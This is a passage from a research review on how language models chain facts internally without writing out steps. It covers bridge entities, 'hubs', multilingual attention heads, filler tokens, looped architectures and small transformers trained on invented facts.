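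| Hops in the question | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: answer | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

For two hops, the order matches what Biran and colleagues found. For four hops in Llama 3, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge does, which should be impossible if the model works through the hops one after another. GPT-J shows no such reversal, though it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

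Liu and colleagues suggest that the reversal happens because early layers recall many things associated with the words so far, which can include the final answer. Attention in later layers then selects from these associations. On this view, the process is only loosely ordered. Taking the hops in sequence is just the most likely path, and an early answer is something like an intuition.

However, an answer can be readable without having much influence. To measure influence, the researchers added noise to the question's subject and recorded the damaged internal states. They inserted these states one at a time into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early states at the last few tokens mattered more than states at the subject, and the difference grew with longer questions. In Llama 3, those early states mattered much less than states at the subject.

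The model with the clearest reversal also relied less on those early states. Llama 3 may often produce a good guess at the answer early on but still depend mainly on what it computes from the subject. Some guesses could come from shortcuts, because selecting questions the model answered correctly doesn't remove those it could answer from part of the wording. The results make a strict sequence of hops unlikely for long questions, but they are weaker evidence against bridges, because a model could both make an early guess and use a bridge.

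### The same bridge from different cues

A hub should not depend on the language of the question. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) examined how models answer the same two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They studied attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer, in Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model has 5,120 heads.

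The researchers kept only questions for which a model knew both facts and could not use an obvious shortcut. Even so, Llama answered just 3,538 of 10,059 correctly in English, or 35 percent. To find the heads that carry the bridge, they scored each head by its importance in three kinds of question:

score = *z*(first hop) + *z*(both hops) − *z*(second hop)

Here *z* puts the three measures on a common scale. A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to work out the bridge but not when the question names it. The researchers then replaced each high-scoring head's output with its average and kept the heads whose replacement made the right answer less likely. This left 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that were important in all five languages. Each language other than English also had 8 to 87 heads of its own, with little overlap between languages.

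Disabling all the shared heads at once cut the typical probability of the right answer by a factor of 2.3 to 7.9, depending on the model and language. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers cut it by about 5 percent at most.

The researchers also doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37 to 52 percent of the errors in Llama and 12 to 35 percent in Qwen, while doubling the output of random heads corrected an average of 10 and 5 percent. In the corrected cases, the models had the facts they needed but had not combined them, and fixing this required no extra layers. The cause of the errors is unclear, but a weak bridge signal alone does not explain them, because the shared heads' output was almost equally strong in successful and failed attempts.

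These experiments mostly test how the bridge travels, but they also give a hint about its form. In one example, the question asked in Korean for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. When the researchers used Patchscopes on an internal state from this question, the model wrote about Australia in English. The Korean question had apparently led to the same concept that an English one would. However, the questions gave people's names in English in every language, so the cues were not completely different. (Kim and colleagues report that translating the names made little difference.)

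*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a model that receives a more distinct kind of cue, a picture. The model sees a national flag and has to answer questions about that country's capital, such as which administrative division the capital belongs to. Across 40 cases, changing the model's representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and also changing its representation of the capital gave more control. The model can therefore use a country it recognises from a flag for at least some further lookups.

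Researchers at Anthropic have gone further and argued that models have a general format for such intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which improves on the logit lens. The older method assumes that every layer represents words as the last layer does. The new one measures how small changes in a layer's state, *h*, affect the last layer's state at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

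*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying a layer's state by *J* converts it into the form the last layer uses, and the usual matrix then turns it into words. Researchers can also use this method to swap the strengths of two words, say "Texas" and "California", without changing the rest of the state.

The patterns this lens finds connect more broadly to the network's weights than other patterns do, in both earlier and later layers. We would expect this if these patterns served as a shared format, in which one part of the network can write a result for many other parts to use. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning.

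The format appears only in some layers, and readings from roughly the first third are mostly noise. Biran and colleagues often found bridges in earlier layers. They studied different models, so the layers can't be compared directly, but a bridge might exist for several layers before most of the network can use it. It could also exist in two forms at once. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary on the Anthropic work, discusses an experiment in which a model seemed to have two ways of using the fact that something was in Spanish, one for ordinary language processing and the other for explicit reports and flexible reasoning. The intervention disrupted only the second. By the working definition, only a representation like the second would count as a hub, because it is available for many purposes.

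## Which real-world facts models join without writing

If silent inference depends on hubs, models should reason more easily through some kinds of bridge than others. Countries look like good bridges because text about a country such as Japan ties it to a capital, a language, a currency and a cuisine, and someone who knows a few of a country's features can often guess others. Facts about a year are harder to guess from each other. Knowing where the 1984 Summer Olympics took place doesn't help anyone guess who won that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. One way to test the hub hypothesis is therefore to compare questions that pass through countries with questions that pass through years, although countries and years also differ in many other ways.

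### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues made this comparison in a broader study of how well models join facts when no shortcut is available. For their dataset, SOCRATES, they left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the team searched large public text collections instead. They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or through a partial match between the question and the answer.

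Their measure, latent composability, counts only the questions for which a model knows both facts:

latent composability = (both facts known and two-hop answer right) / (both facts known)

Suppose a model knows both facts for 500 of 1,000 questions and answers 400 of those 500 correctly without writing the bridge. Its latent composability is 80 percent, even if it misses the other 500. The measure leaves those questions out so that gaps in the model's knowledge don't count as failures to combine facts.

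The best models scored 80 percent when the bridge was a country and 5 percent when it was a year. The team also found the bridge in the models' internal states more often for question types with higher composability.

The hub hypothesis would predict this if countries have good hubs and years have poor ones. But Balesni and colleagues attributed failures to the second lookup, whereas when the bridge is a year, it often doesn't seem to appear at all. The reading method may partly explain this. Many models treat "Japan" as one token but split "1984" into two or more, which could make a year harder to detect even when the model has found it.

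### What else differs between a country and a year

The filters in SOCRATES address the most obvious rival explanations, so shortcuts and lucky guesses should contribute little to either score, and not knowing the separate facts should not affect them. But the filters don't make countries and years comparable in other ways.

One difference is how firmly a model knows the facts. A model passes the check on single facts whether it barely remembers someone's birth year or knows it as well as the capital of France. If models generally know facts about years less firmly, they could fail more often to combine those facts, even when they pass the check on each one.

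The number of possible bridges probably matters less than it seems to, because there are about 200 countries and most famous people were born within the last 200 years or so. Shalev and colleagues found signs that models consider several candidate bridges at once. A model with a rough idea of someone's birth date might consider 1983, 1984 and 1985, which lead to three unrelated Nobel laureates. However, a model that is unsure whether a singer comes from Spain or Portugal can still get some questions right, such as which continent the singer's country is in.

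Years also tend to come at the end of a fact, as in "The album came out in 1984", while countries often come first, as in "Japan's capital is Tokyo". The year 1984 appears in a very large number of facts, so Bostock's version of the hub hypothesis, which requires only many different facts, doesn't explain a score of 5 percent. The version suggested by Balesni and colleagues, in which a bridge may have to occur both as a subject and as an object, fits the result better.

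Yang and colleagues suspected that training data more often combines facts about countries with other facts. Some later work makes this plausible. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), every bridge was a person from a set of 100,000, so the bridges didn't differ in kind. Models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they usually failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend if the person was in a held-out group. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that a small model could use a fact for the second hop only if that fact had already served as a second hop in training. If large models learn the same way, the gap between countries and years may come more from how people write about them than from how many correlated features they have.

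At least in small models, a good country hub isn't enough by itself for joining facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 chains with famous bridge entities, such as France and Leonardo da Vinci. The models got nearly all the separate facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly in the first phrasing. Even those scores may overstate how well the models join facts, since one chain goes from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, and a model could easily link the Eiffel Tower to Paris directly.

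When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model would typically answer "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen". It had found the bridge and could print it, but didn't go on to find the capital. These models very likely have many facts about Denmark, including its capital, so having too few spokes can't fully explain the mistake.

### Chains that run through numbers

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent on two-hop questions from a dataset that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published in January 2026. In many of these questions, the bridge between the two facts is a number. One question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

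Each question starts with a fact that gives a number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in a given year. Some questions go on to ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday. For example, one three-hop question asks for the day of the month on which the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of lanthanum) was born. Lanthanum is element 57, and the 1957 winner was Albert Camus, who was born on 7 November.

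Greenblatt tried to make shortcuts difficult by joining unrelated facts. Every template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. Text so often introduces Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop one. To check the individual facts, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 the single-hop questions, and it got 99.7 percent right. With written reasoning, it got 96.8 percent of the full questions right.

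Without written reasoning, GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions right. Two more recent models did better, especially with filler tokens, which are irrelevant tokens placed between the question and the answer. Here the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
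|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a steeper drop than accumulating errors would produce. A two-hop question requires one join between facts, a three-hop question two, and a four-hop question three. If Gemini 3 Pro made each join correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get 0.6² = 36 percent of three-hop questions right and 0.6³ ≈ 22 percent of four-hop questions. Its actual three-hop score was close to this, at 34 percent, but its four-hop score was far lower than predicted. The comparison is rough because the longer questions use different combinations of facts, but it suggests that something besides accumulating errors limits the model.

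One possible reason models fail to join facts without writing is that they run out of layers. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small networks from scratch on questions with two to four hops. The number of layers the networks needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. If each extra hop multiplied the necessary data by ten, for instance, four hops would take a hundred times as much data as two.

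Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back. But the service he used could have failed to return reasoning that did take place. He put the chance that this seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10 percent. The near-chance results on four hops support his estimate, because a model that was writing out its steps should have done much better.

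### What filler tokens add

A filler token carries no information about the question, but the network still processes it through every layer, which gives the model another position at which to compute and store something. Filler doesn't add layers, and information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones. So if a model finds the bridge in too late a layer to use it, filler can't directly fix that, though it might help the model find the bridge in an earlier layer.

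Models released before 2024 could not use filler in this way, according to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an earlier post by Greenblatt. In that study, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 percent on fairly easy competition mathematics. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much, on both the mathematics and the multi-hop questions.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studies what happens at the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as "What is the last letter in the name of the Indian state Haryana's capital?", rows of dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61 to 70 percent and Kimi's from 69 to 75 percent. Filler before the question didn't help. Scrambled number or letter sequences helped less than dots or ordinary counting.

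They also asked the models to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Using the logit lens, they could read the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

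To test whether the model uses these numbers, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same amount to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. They took what the model had stored at the dots for one question and inserted it into the other. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. The stored numbers affect the answer, but such a low rate suggests that the model also relies on information from elsewhere.

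### Whether a number can be a hub

Numbers have many cues and many properties. For example, 43 is the atomic number of technetium, and Idaho was the 43rd state to join the union. Neither fact makes the other more likely, and the same is true of nearly everything else about 43. If models can reason through numbers, an entity hub doesn't need correlated features. Correlations would still explain how a network comes to group robins with sparrows, but individual bridges would require something else, perhaps only that they appear in many training facts, as the answer in some and the subject in others.

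The experiments with dots partly support the idea that numbers are hubs. Swapping a stored number changed the sum, but a hub for 43 should also lead to technetium (element 43) and Idaho (the 43rd state). Addition tests only one use of a number, and it works the same way for every number. A model could therefore have a good procedure for adding numbers without having a representation of 43 from which it can look up facts.

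Greenblatt asked models to add the numbers from two facts and, in a harder version, to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of the sums right but only 7.3 percent of the elements. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 and 36.0 percent. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but the difference is too small to explain the gaps. The models could produce the number but mostly could not use it for another lookup, the same problem Balesni and colleagues described with Hay. Another possible explanation is that computing a sum takes longer than recalling a stored number, so the result may come too late in the network for the element lookup.

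Years also work as bridges for at least one model. Greenblatt lists 20 three-hop questions, ten that Gemini 3 Pro got right and ten that it got wrong. Eight of the ten it got right ask about an award in a year such as 1957, compared with one of the ten it got wrong. Twenty questions are too few to establish much, and the model might go straight from 57 to the 1957 winner without representing the full year. Still, if years were inherently bad bridges, as the 5 percent in SOCRATES might suggest, we would expect the opposite pattern. Greenblatt suspects, with low confidence, that Gemini 3 Pro simply knows award winners very well.

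His test of more familiar facts suggests a similar explanation. When he asked only about well-known facts, all with numbers as bridges, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, so familiarity can make a large difference even when the kind of bridge stays the same. (Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60 to 53 percent, which he thought might reflect its better recall of award winners.) Hubs may therefore not explain the whole gap between countries and years. A better test would compare bridges of one kind, such as widely discussed and obscure countries, while matching how well the model recalls each separate fact.

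The improvement since GPT-4 also needs explaining, because GPT-4's training text surely included plenty of facts about small numbers too, yet it answered fewer than one in ten of the two-hop questions. Larger models may depend less on how often facts appear in the data, or more training may have given them better number hubs. We can't tell which from the scores, because companies rarely disclose a model's size or training data. Newer models also weren't always better, since Opus 4 outscored the later and cheaper Opus 4.5.

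### When the facts are in the prompt

Models do far better when they don't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as one listing the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. When he repeated the tables and the question, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions without writing any steps.

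The network therefore has enough layers to make several lookups in a row, but it has trouble when the facts are in its weights. This fits the hub hypothesis reasonably well. In the tables, each bridge is written the same way where one lookup ends and the next begins, so the model only has to match identical text. For facts stored in the weights, a hub would have to provide that common form. But the tables may also help because attention can read them in many layers, whereas a stored fact may be available in only a few.

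Not every model can match text in the prompt, either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that three others were born in the same years as them, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing among the three years, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, though some reached about 50 percent when the prompt contained no other text. Opus 4.5's near-perfect scores must be due partly to its scale or training, as well as to having the facts in the prompt.

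### Longer chains in newer models

Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Early reports had suggested that Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematics problems that take people 30 minutes. Subramani had suspected that Astra had seen those problems in training, but this is less likely for his own questions because they were new.

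Four of them form a series. In the shortest, the model has to find the inventor for whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions:

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
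| With the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| With Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is about four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and that Sol's was two or three. He ran each question at least 20 times, but chose the questions informally and wasn't sure he had counted the hops consistently.

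The last two rows are the most relevant to the hub hypothesis. Astra could usually continue from Ulm when the question named it, but usually failed when it first had to work out Ulm from Einstein, even though that link is well known. Astra may be able to name and read about Ulm easily but not use it easily as an unwritten intermediate step. Or the extra hop may just have made the chain too long.

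Astra may also differ from earlier models in its design. Fortune (2026) covered reports that it is a looped transformer, in which a block of layers processes the same tokens several times before the model writes anything. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that Astra's hidden serial depth, roughly the number of steps it can take in sequence without writing, is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. Subramani thinks looping could still help a great deal, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. After working out that Einstein was born in Ulm, for example, the model could pass that result back through the layers that look up facts about places. If Subramani is right, Astra could have improved without better hubs.

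## What small models need in their training data to join two facts

To find out which training examples let a model join two facts, researchers train small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) from random weights on invented facts. They know everything in the training data, so they can leave out one kind of example at a time and see which questions the model then gets wrong.

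### An invented world with held-out questions

Much of this work follows the pattern set by *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Its invented world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all represented by meaningless tokens. Each entity has 20 randomly chosen relations, each leading to another random entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Chaining these facts gives about 800,000 possible two-hop questions. An eight-layer network modelled on GPT-2 reads the subject and both relations and has to produce the answer as its next token.

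Training states all 40,000 facts individually. However, the researchers keep 5 percent of the facts out of every two-hop training question. These are isolated facts, and the other 95 percent are practised facts. A small example with people in place of tokens shows why the split is useful:

- Ann's boss is Ben (practised).
- Ben's neighbour is Cal (practised).
- Dan's boss is Ben (isolated).
- Ben's doctor is Eve (isolated).

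Some training questions use the first fact, such as one about Ann's boss's landlord. Others use the second, such as one about the neighbour of Fay's cousin, who is also Ben. No training question uses the last two facts. That leaves four test questions that go through Ben:

| Test question | First fact | Second fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's boss's neighbour | practised | practised | Cal |
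| Dan's boss's neighbour | isolated | practised | Cal |
| Ann's boss's doctor | practised | isolated | Eve |
| Dan's boss's doctor | isolated | isolated | Eve |

The training data includes all four facts but none of the four questions. If learning both facts were enough to answer a question, the network would do equally well on every row.

### Joining comes long after memorising

Wang and colleagues' network had memorised its training data after about 14,000 steps, with over 99 percent accuracy on both the facts and the two-hop training questions. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new questions with two practised facts. With further training, accuracy on these questions approached 100 percent after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on questions with two isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

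The delay depended on how many two-hop questions the training data contained for each practised fact. In the main run, this ratio was 7.2. At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7 percent of new questions right before it had finished memorising. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made little difference, so the ratio mattered more than the amount of data.

Wang and colleagues explain this by counting what the network has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything must store 38,000 practised facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, or 311,600 items in total. A network that looks up the bridge and then the answer needs at most two copies of each practised fact, or 76,000 items. At a ratio of 18, memorising takes 722,000 items, while looking up still takes at most 76,000. A hub saves links in a similar way. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the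 weights and so favours solutions that store less. Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, as this explanation predicts.

The network needs the second copy because its layers run in order. The researchers traced the trained network's computation and found that the lower layers look up the bridge and the upper layers look up the answer. The network stores a copy of practised facts in the upper layers because training questions use them there. No training question uses the fact about Ben's doctor as its second half, so the network never has to store that fact in the upper layers.

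A comparison task supports this account. When the researchers trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age, the networks did learn to use isolated facts, although again only after very long training. A network can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs to store each age only once. Two-hop questions therefore seem to be hard because the network has to make one lookup after the other.

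In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' values and only compared those entities with others. The network still got 99.3 percent of new comparisons right, and its internal states contained most of the missing values. Training had stored conclusions that no sentence in the data stated. Until now, this was only a possible explanation for silent answers about invented people.

### Which exposures matter

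*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same invented world but tested all four kinds of question. The network first memorised, then learned to join two practised facts. Much later, in runs of up to three weeks, it also learned to answer questions like the one about Dan's boss's neighbour, where only the first fact is isolated, but it never learned to use an isolated fact for the second hop.

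The two hops differ because a transformer processes tokens from left to right. Its internal state after "Dan, boss" is the same whether the text stops there or continues with a question about a neighbour, so learning the single fact also trains the state that the two-hop question uses. The second hop does not benefit in this way, because the network reads Ben as a token in the statement "Ben, doctor, Eve", but in the question about Ann's boss's doctor, Ben exists only as a pattern inside the network.

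Even in the first hop, networks did not learn to use isolated facts when 30 or 50 percent of the facts were practised, but they did when 80 percent were.

In one run, Ye and colleagues left out every statement of a single fact and trained only on two-hop questions. The network still learned to answer new combinations, though more slowly. No training example stated that Ann's boss is Ben, so the network had to infer the bridge, Ben, from the answers. It could do so because "Ann's boss" and "Fay's cousin" have the same neighbour, the same landlord and so on. This resembles how categories emerge when several cues lead to one set of properties. It also answers a doubt about using categories as a model for individuals, because a network can apparently discover an individual from shared answers much as it discovers a kind from shared features.

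In another experiment, some facts appeared in the training questions only as first hops. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts for the second hop, but did as well as before on the rest. The same thing happened when the training data also stated each of these facts on its own. Facts that appeared more often as second hops became usable earlier.

These runs also suggest that whether a bridge can be read out of a network may not reliably indicate whether the network uses it to answer. During the memorisation stage, when the network could answer very few new questions, the logit lens already showed the correct bridge 92 percent of the time for practised facts. In another run, with no statements of the practised facts, the network could at first often name the bridge when asked for it directly, but it lost this ability as it got better at two-hop questions.

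### Whether there is one Ben

If the network has a hub for Ben, "Ann's boss" and "Dan's boss" should lead to the same internal pattern. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, tested this by giving a network a two-hop question from its training data and replacing the bridge's pattern, in the fifth of eight layers, with one taken from a different fact that ends at the same entity. In the example, this would mean running the network on "Dan, boss", copying the resulting pattern for Ben into the question about Ann's boss's neighbour, and checking whether the answer is still Cal.

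A network could pass this test by ignoring the inserted pattern, so the researchers also inserted random noise in its place, and accuracy fell. They took the pattern at the second relation from a question with a different answer, so it could not already contain the right answer.

Early in training, the exchange usually failed. The network represented Ben differently in each question, even though it answered the training questions correctly. Exchanges between practised facts began to succeed at about the time the network learned to join two practised facts. Exchanges that used patterns from isolated facts began to succeed later, at about the time the network began to answer questions like the one about Dan's boss's neighbour.

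Ye and colleagues had run a complementary test, in which the answer should change. They copied a bridge's pattern from one question into one with a different bridge. If Ben's pattern replaces someone else's in a question about a landlord, the network should output Ben's landlord. The swap almost never worked during the memorisation stage but did later, mainly in the middle layers. Together, the two tests come close to the working test for a hub.

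A shared pattern is not enough, however. In a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, patterns for the same entity became similar early, but accuracy on new questions improved only later. Ye and colleagues conclude that the network has to learn both to represent the bridge consistently and to look something up from that representation. Small networks happen to learn both at about the same time.

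The August study also found slight signs of category structure. Entities had more similar patterns when the facts linked them to more of the same neighbours, such as the same entities pointing to them or the same answers. Sharing only the types of outgoing relation made almost no difference. Because the facts were random, most pairs shared very little, so this is weak evidence that what makes two birds similar also affects individuals.

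### Why the second hop fails, and how a loop repairs it

The network has a usable pattern for Ben by the fifth layer, and its training data included who Ben's doctor is, yet it cannot answer the question about Ann's boss's doctor. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network processes "Ben, doctor", its lower layers find Eve, and the upper layers only have to turn the pattern for Eve into the word "Eve", so they aren't trained to look up a doctor.

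Two measurements agree with this. For single facts, one fixed linear formula could predict the last layer's state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, which suggests that little reasoning remained after that layer. The formula did much worse for two-hop questions. In layers 6 to 8, blocking attention from the relation's position to the subject hardly affected single facts, but blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero.

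If this diagnosis is right, supplying the missing training should fix the problem. The researchers took a trained network and gave its upper layers the isolated facts in internal form. For example, the input was a pattern for Ben and a pattern for "doctor", and the correct answer was Eve. This training included no two-hop questions, but the network became much better at using isolated facts for the second hop.

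A loop achieves the same thing without a separate stage of training. The input passes through four layers, and the result then passes through the same four again, so one set of weights does both hops. A fact learned on the first pass is automatically available on the second. (Reports attribute a design of this type to GPT-6 Astra.) These are the results for GPT-style networks:

| Facts in the question | Standard network | Looped network | Looped network, real facts |
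|---|---|---|---|
| Both practised | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated, then practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised, then isolated | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Both isolated | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

Looped networks did better with more layers. On questions with two isolated facts, a four-layer network got around 10 percent right, an eight-layer one got about 60 percent, and deeper ones did better still.

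Reusing the layers also changed how the network represented entities. The first layer has to handle Ben both as a word and as the result of an earlier lookup, so the two forms need to match. Their similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and −0.003 in the standard one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The standard network has a consistent pattern for Ben as a bridge, but that pattern is unrelated to the one that lets it retrieve what it has read about him. Balesni and colleagues suspected this mismatch in the case of Hay, whom a model could name but not use.

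The real facts came from Wikidata and concerned 14,995 entities, but the researchers chose an unusually densely connected set, starting from 100 people with many connections in both directions. The training set again had 7.2 two-hop questions per practised fact. An ordinary collection of facts would have a much lower ratio, such as the figure of about 0.5 that the study cites for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of real-world multi-hop questions. Earlier researchers had raised that dataset's ratio to 6.25 by adding facts, after which a network could join practised facts but still not isolated ones.

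### Practising the bridge by itself

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried a much smaller fix. They trained their networks on single facts, with no two-hop questions, and added one kind of example, in which the input is a bridge entity and the correct output is the same entity. Besides learning that Ann's boss is Ben and that Ben's neighbour is Cal, the network learned to answer "Ben" with "Ben".

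With only one type of first relation, the extra examples gave standard networks near-perfect accuracy on two-hop questions that they otherwise failed. When the researchers removed or scrambled some of these examples, accuracy fell roughly in proportion, so each bridge seems to need its own examples.

This looks like strong support for the idea that a bridge has to work both as an output and as an input. But the researchers found that the network was mostly using a shortcut. They showed this with a simplified model in which each input token adds a fixed score to every possible answer, and the highest total wins. Suppose that both "Ann" and "Ben" add 2 points to Ben and 1 to Cal, "boss" adds 3 to everyone who could be a boss, and "neighbour" adds 6 to everyone who could be a neighbour (the numbers are made up). These are the totals:

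| Input | Ben | Cal | Any other neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann, boss | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, neighbour | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Ann, boss, neighbour | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Ann, neighbour | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The first three rows are training examples, and the fourth is the new question, which the model answers correctly. But the last row shows that the model would also give Cal as Ann's own neighbour. It never looks up Ben's neighbour, because "Ann" already adds a point to Cal.

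"Ann" gets that point because gradient descent tends to find solutions in which tokens share a few patterns. With the extra example, "Ben" must give high scores to both Ben and Cal. "Ann" must also give Ben a high score, so the simplest solution is to reuse the whole pattern for "Ben", including the point for Cal. Similarly, the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues at first extend a canary's properties to the salmon. Lin and colleagues proved that the simplified model with one first relation answers two-hop questions correctly when trained with the extra examples and fails without them.

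The shortcut also explains why accuracy fell as the researchers increased the number of first relations from one to nine. If Ann has a boss, a cousin and seven other contacts, her token has to combine information from all nine people and can no longer indicate whose neighbour the question is about. Accuracy fell in much the same way in full GPT-2-style networks. Starting from very small weights or using more weight decay helped, and in those networks the pattern for "Ann's boss" moved closer to the pattern for Ben, a more hub-like arrangement. Lin and colleagues also saw signs of the shortcut in large pretrained models after further training on single facts.

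### What silent joining costs

Storing facts twice should use twice as much of a network's capacity. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) looked directly for this extra use of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits of information per parameter. If that limit holds, the largest set of facts a network can handle indicates how it stores them.

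Suppose that there are 10,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people, all random. Picking one person out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so one copy of the facts takes about 2.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the three ways of answering every two-hop question would need networks of very different sizes:

| What the network stores | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Each fact once | 1.1 million |
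| Each fact twice | 2.3 million |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 19.2 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. When the networks answered without writing out steps, the results fit two copies of the facts far better than either alternative. When the networks wrote the bridge before the answer, the results suggested a single copy.

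Held-out questions pointed the same way. Without written steps, no network could use a fact for the second hop if it had never served there in training. With written steps, the networks always could, because they then read Ben's name as ordinary input. (Writing did not fix everything. It never helped with people who had not appeared as the subject of a two-hop question.)

The measurements are less exact than they look in the table. On single facts alone, these networks stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, so 2 bits is only an approximate benchmark. Probes also failed to find the bridge in networks that clearly generalised, doing no better than in networks that had only memorised, although Wang and colleagues had read it easily in their networks. Perhaps these networks represent the bridge in a form the probes could not read, as in the run where Ye and colleagues' network could no longer name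 it.

Some of the smaller networks never learned to join facts when each person had 4 relations instead of 17. With fewer single facts to learn, each two-hop question counted for more in training, and the networks used up their capacity memorising the answers. Johnston and colleagues describe these networks as trapped, because switching to lookups would have let them answer more questions, but only after losing answers they had already memorised.

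Longer chains need more data as well as more capacity. Yao and colleagues measured how much more in a world of 500 people with 20 relations. Questions starting from 100 of those people could number 40,000 with two hops, 800,000 with three and 16 million with four. Near-perfect accuracy took 20,000 training questions for two hops, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. With half as many, accuracy was 4.9 percent on three hops and 6.3 percent on four. The researchers tried only a few amounts, so the true thresholds could be lower.

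The number of possible combinations seems to cause most of the increase. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. But the networks trained on only half of the possible two-hop questions, a quarter of the three-hop ones and an eighth of the four-hop ones.

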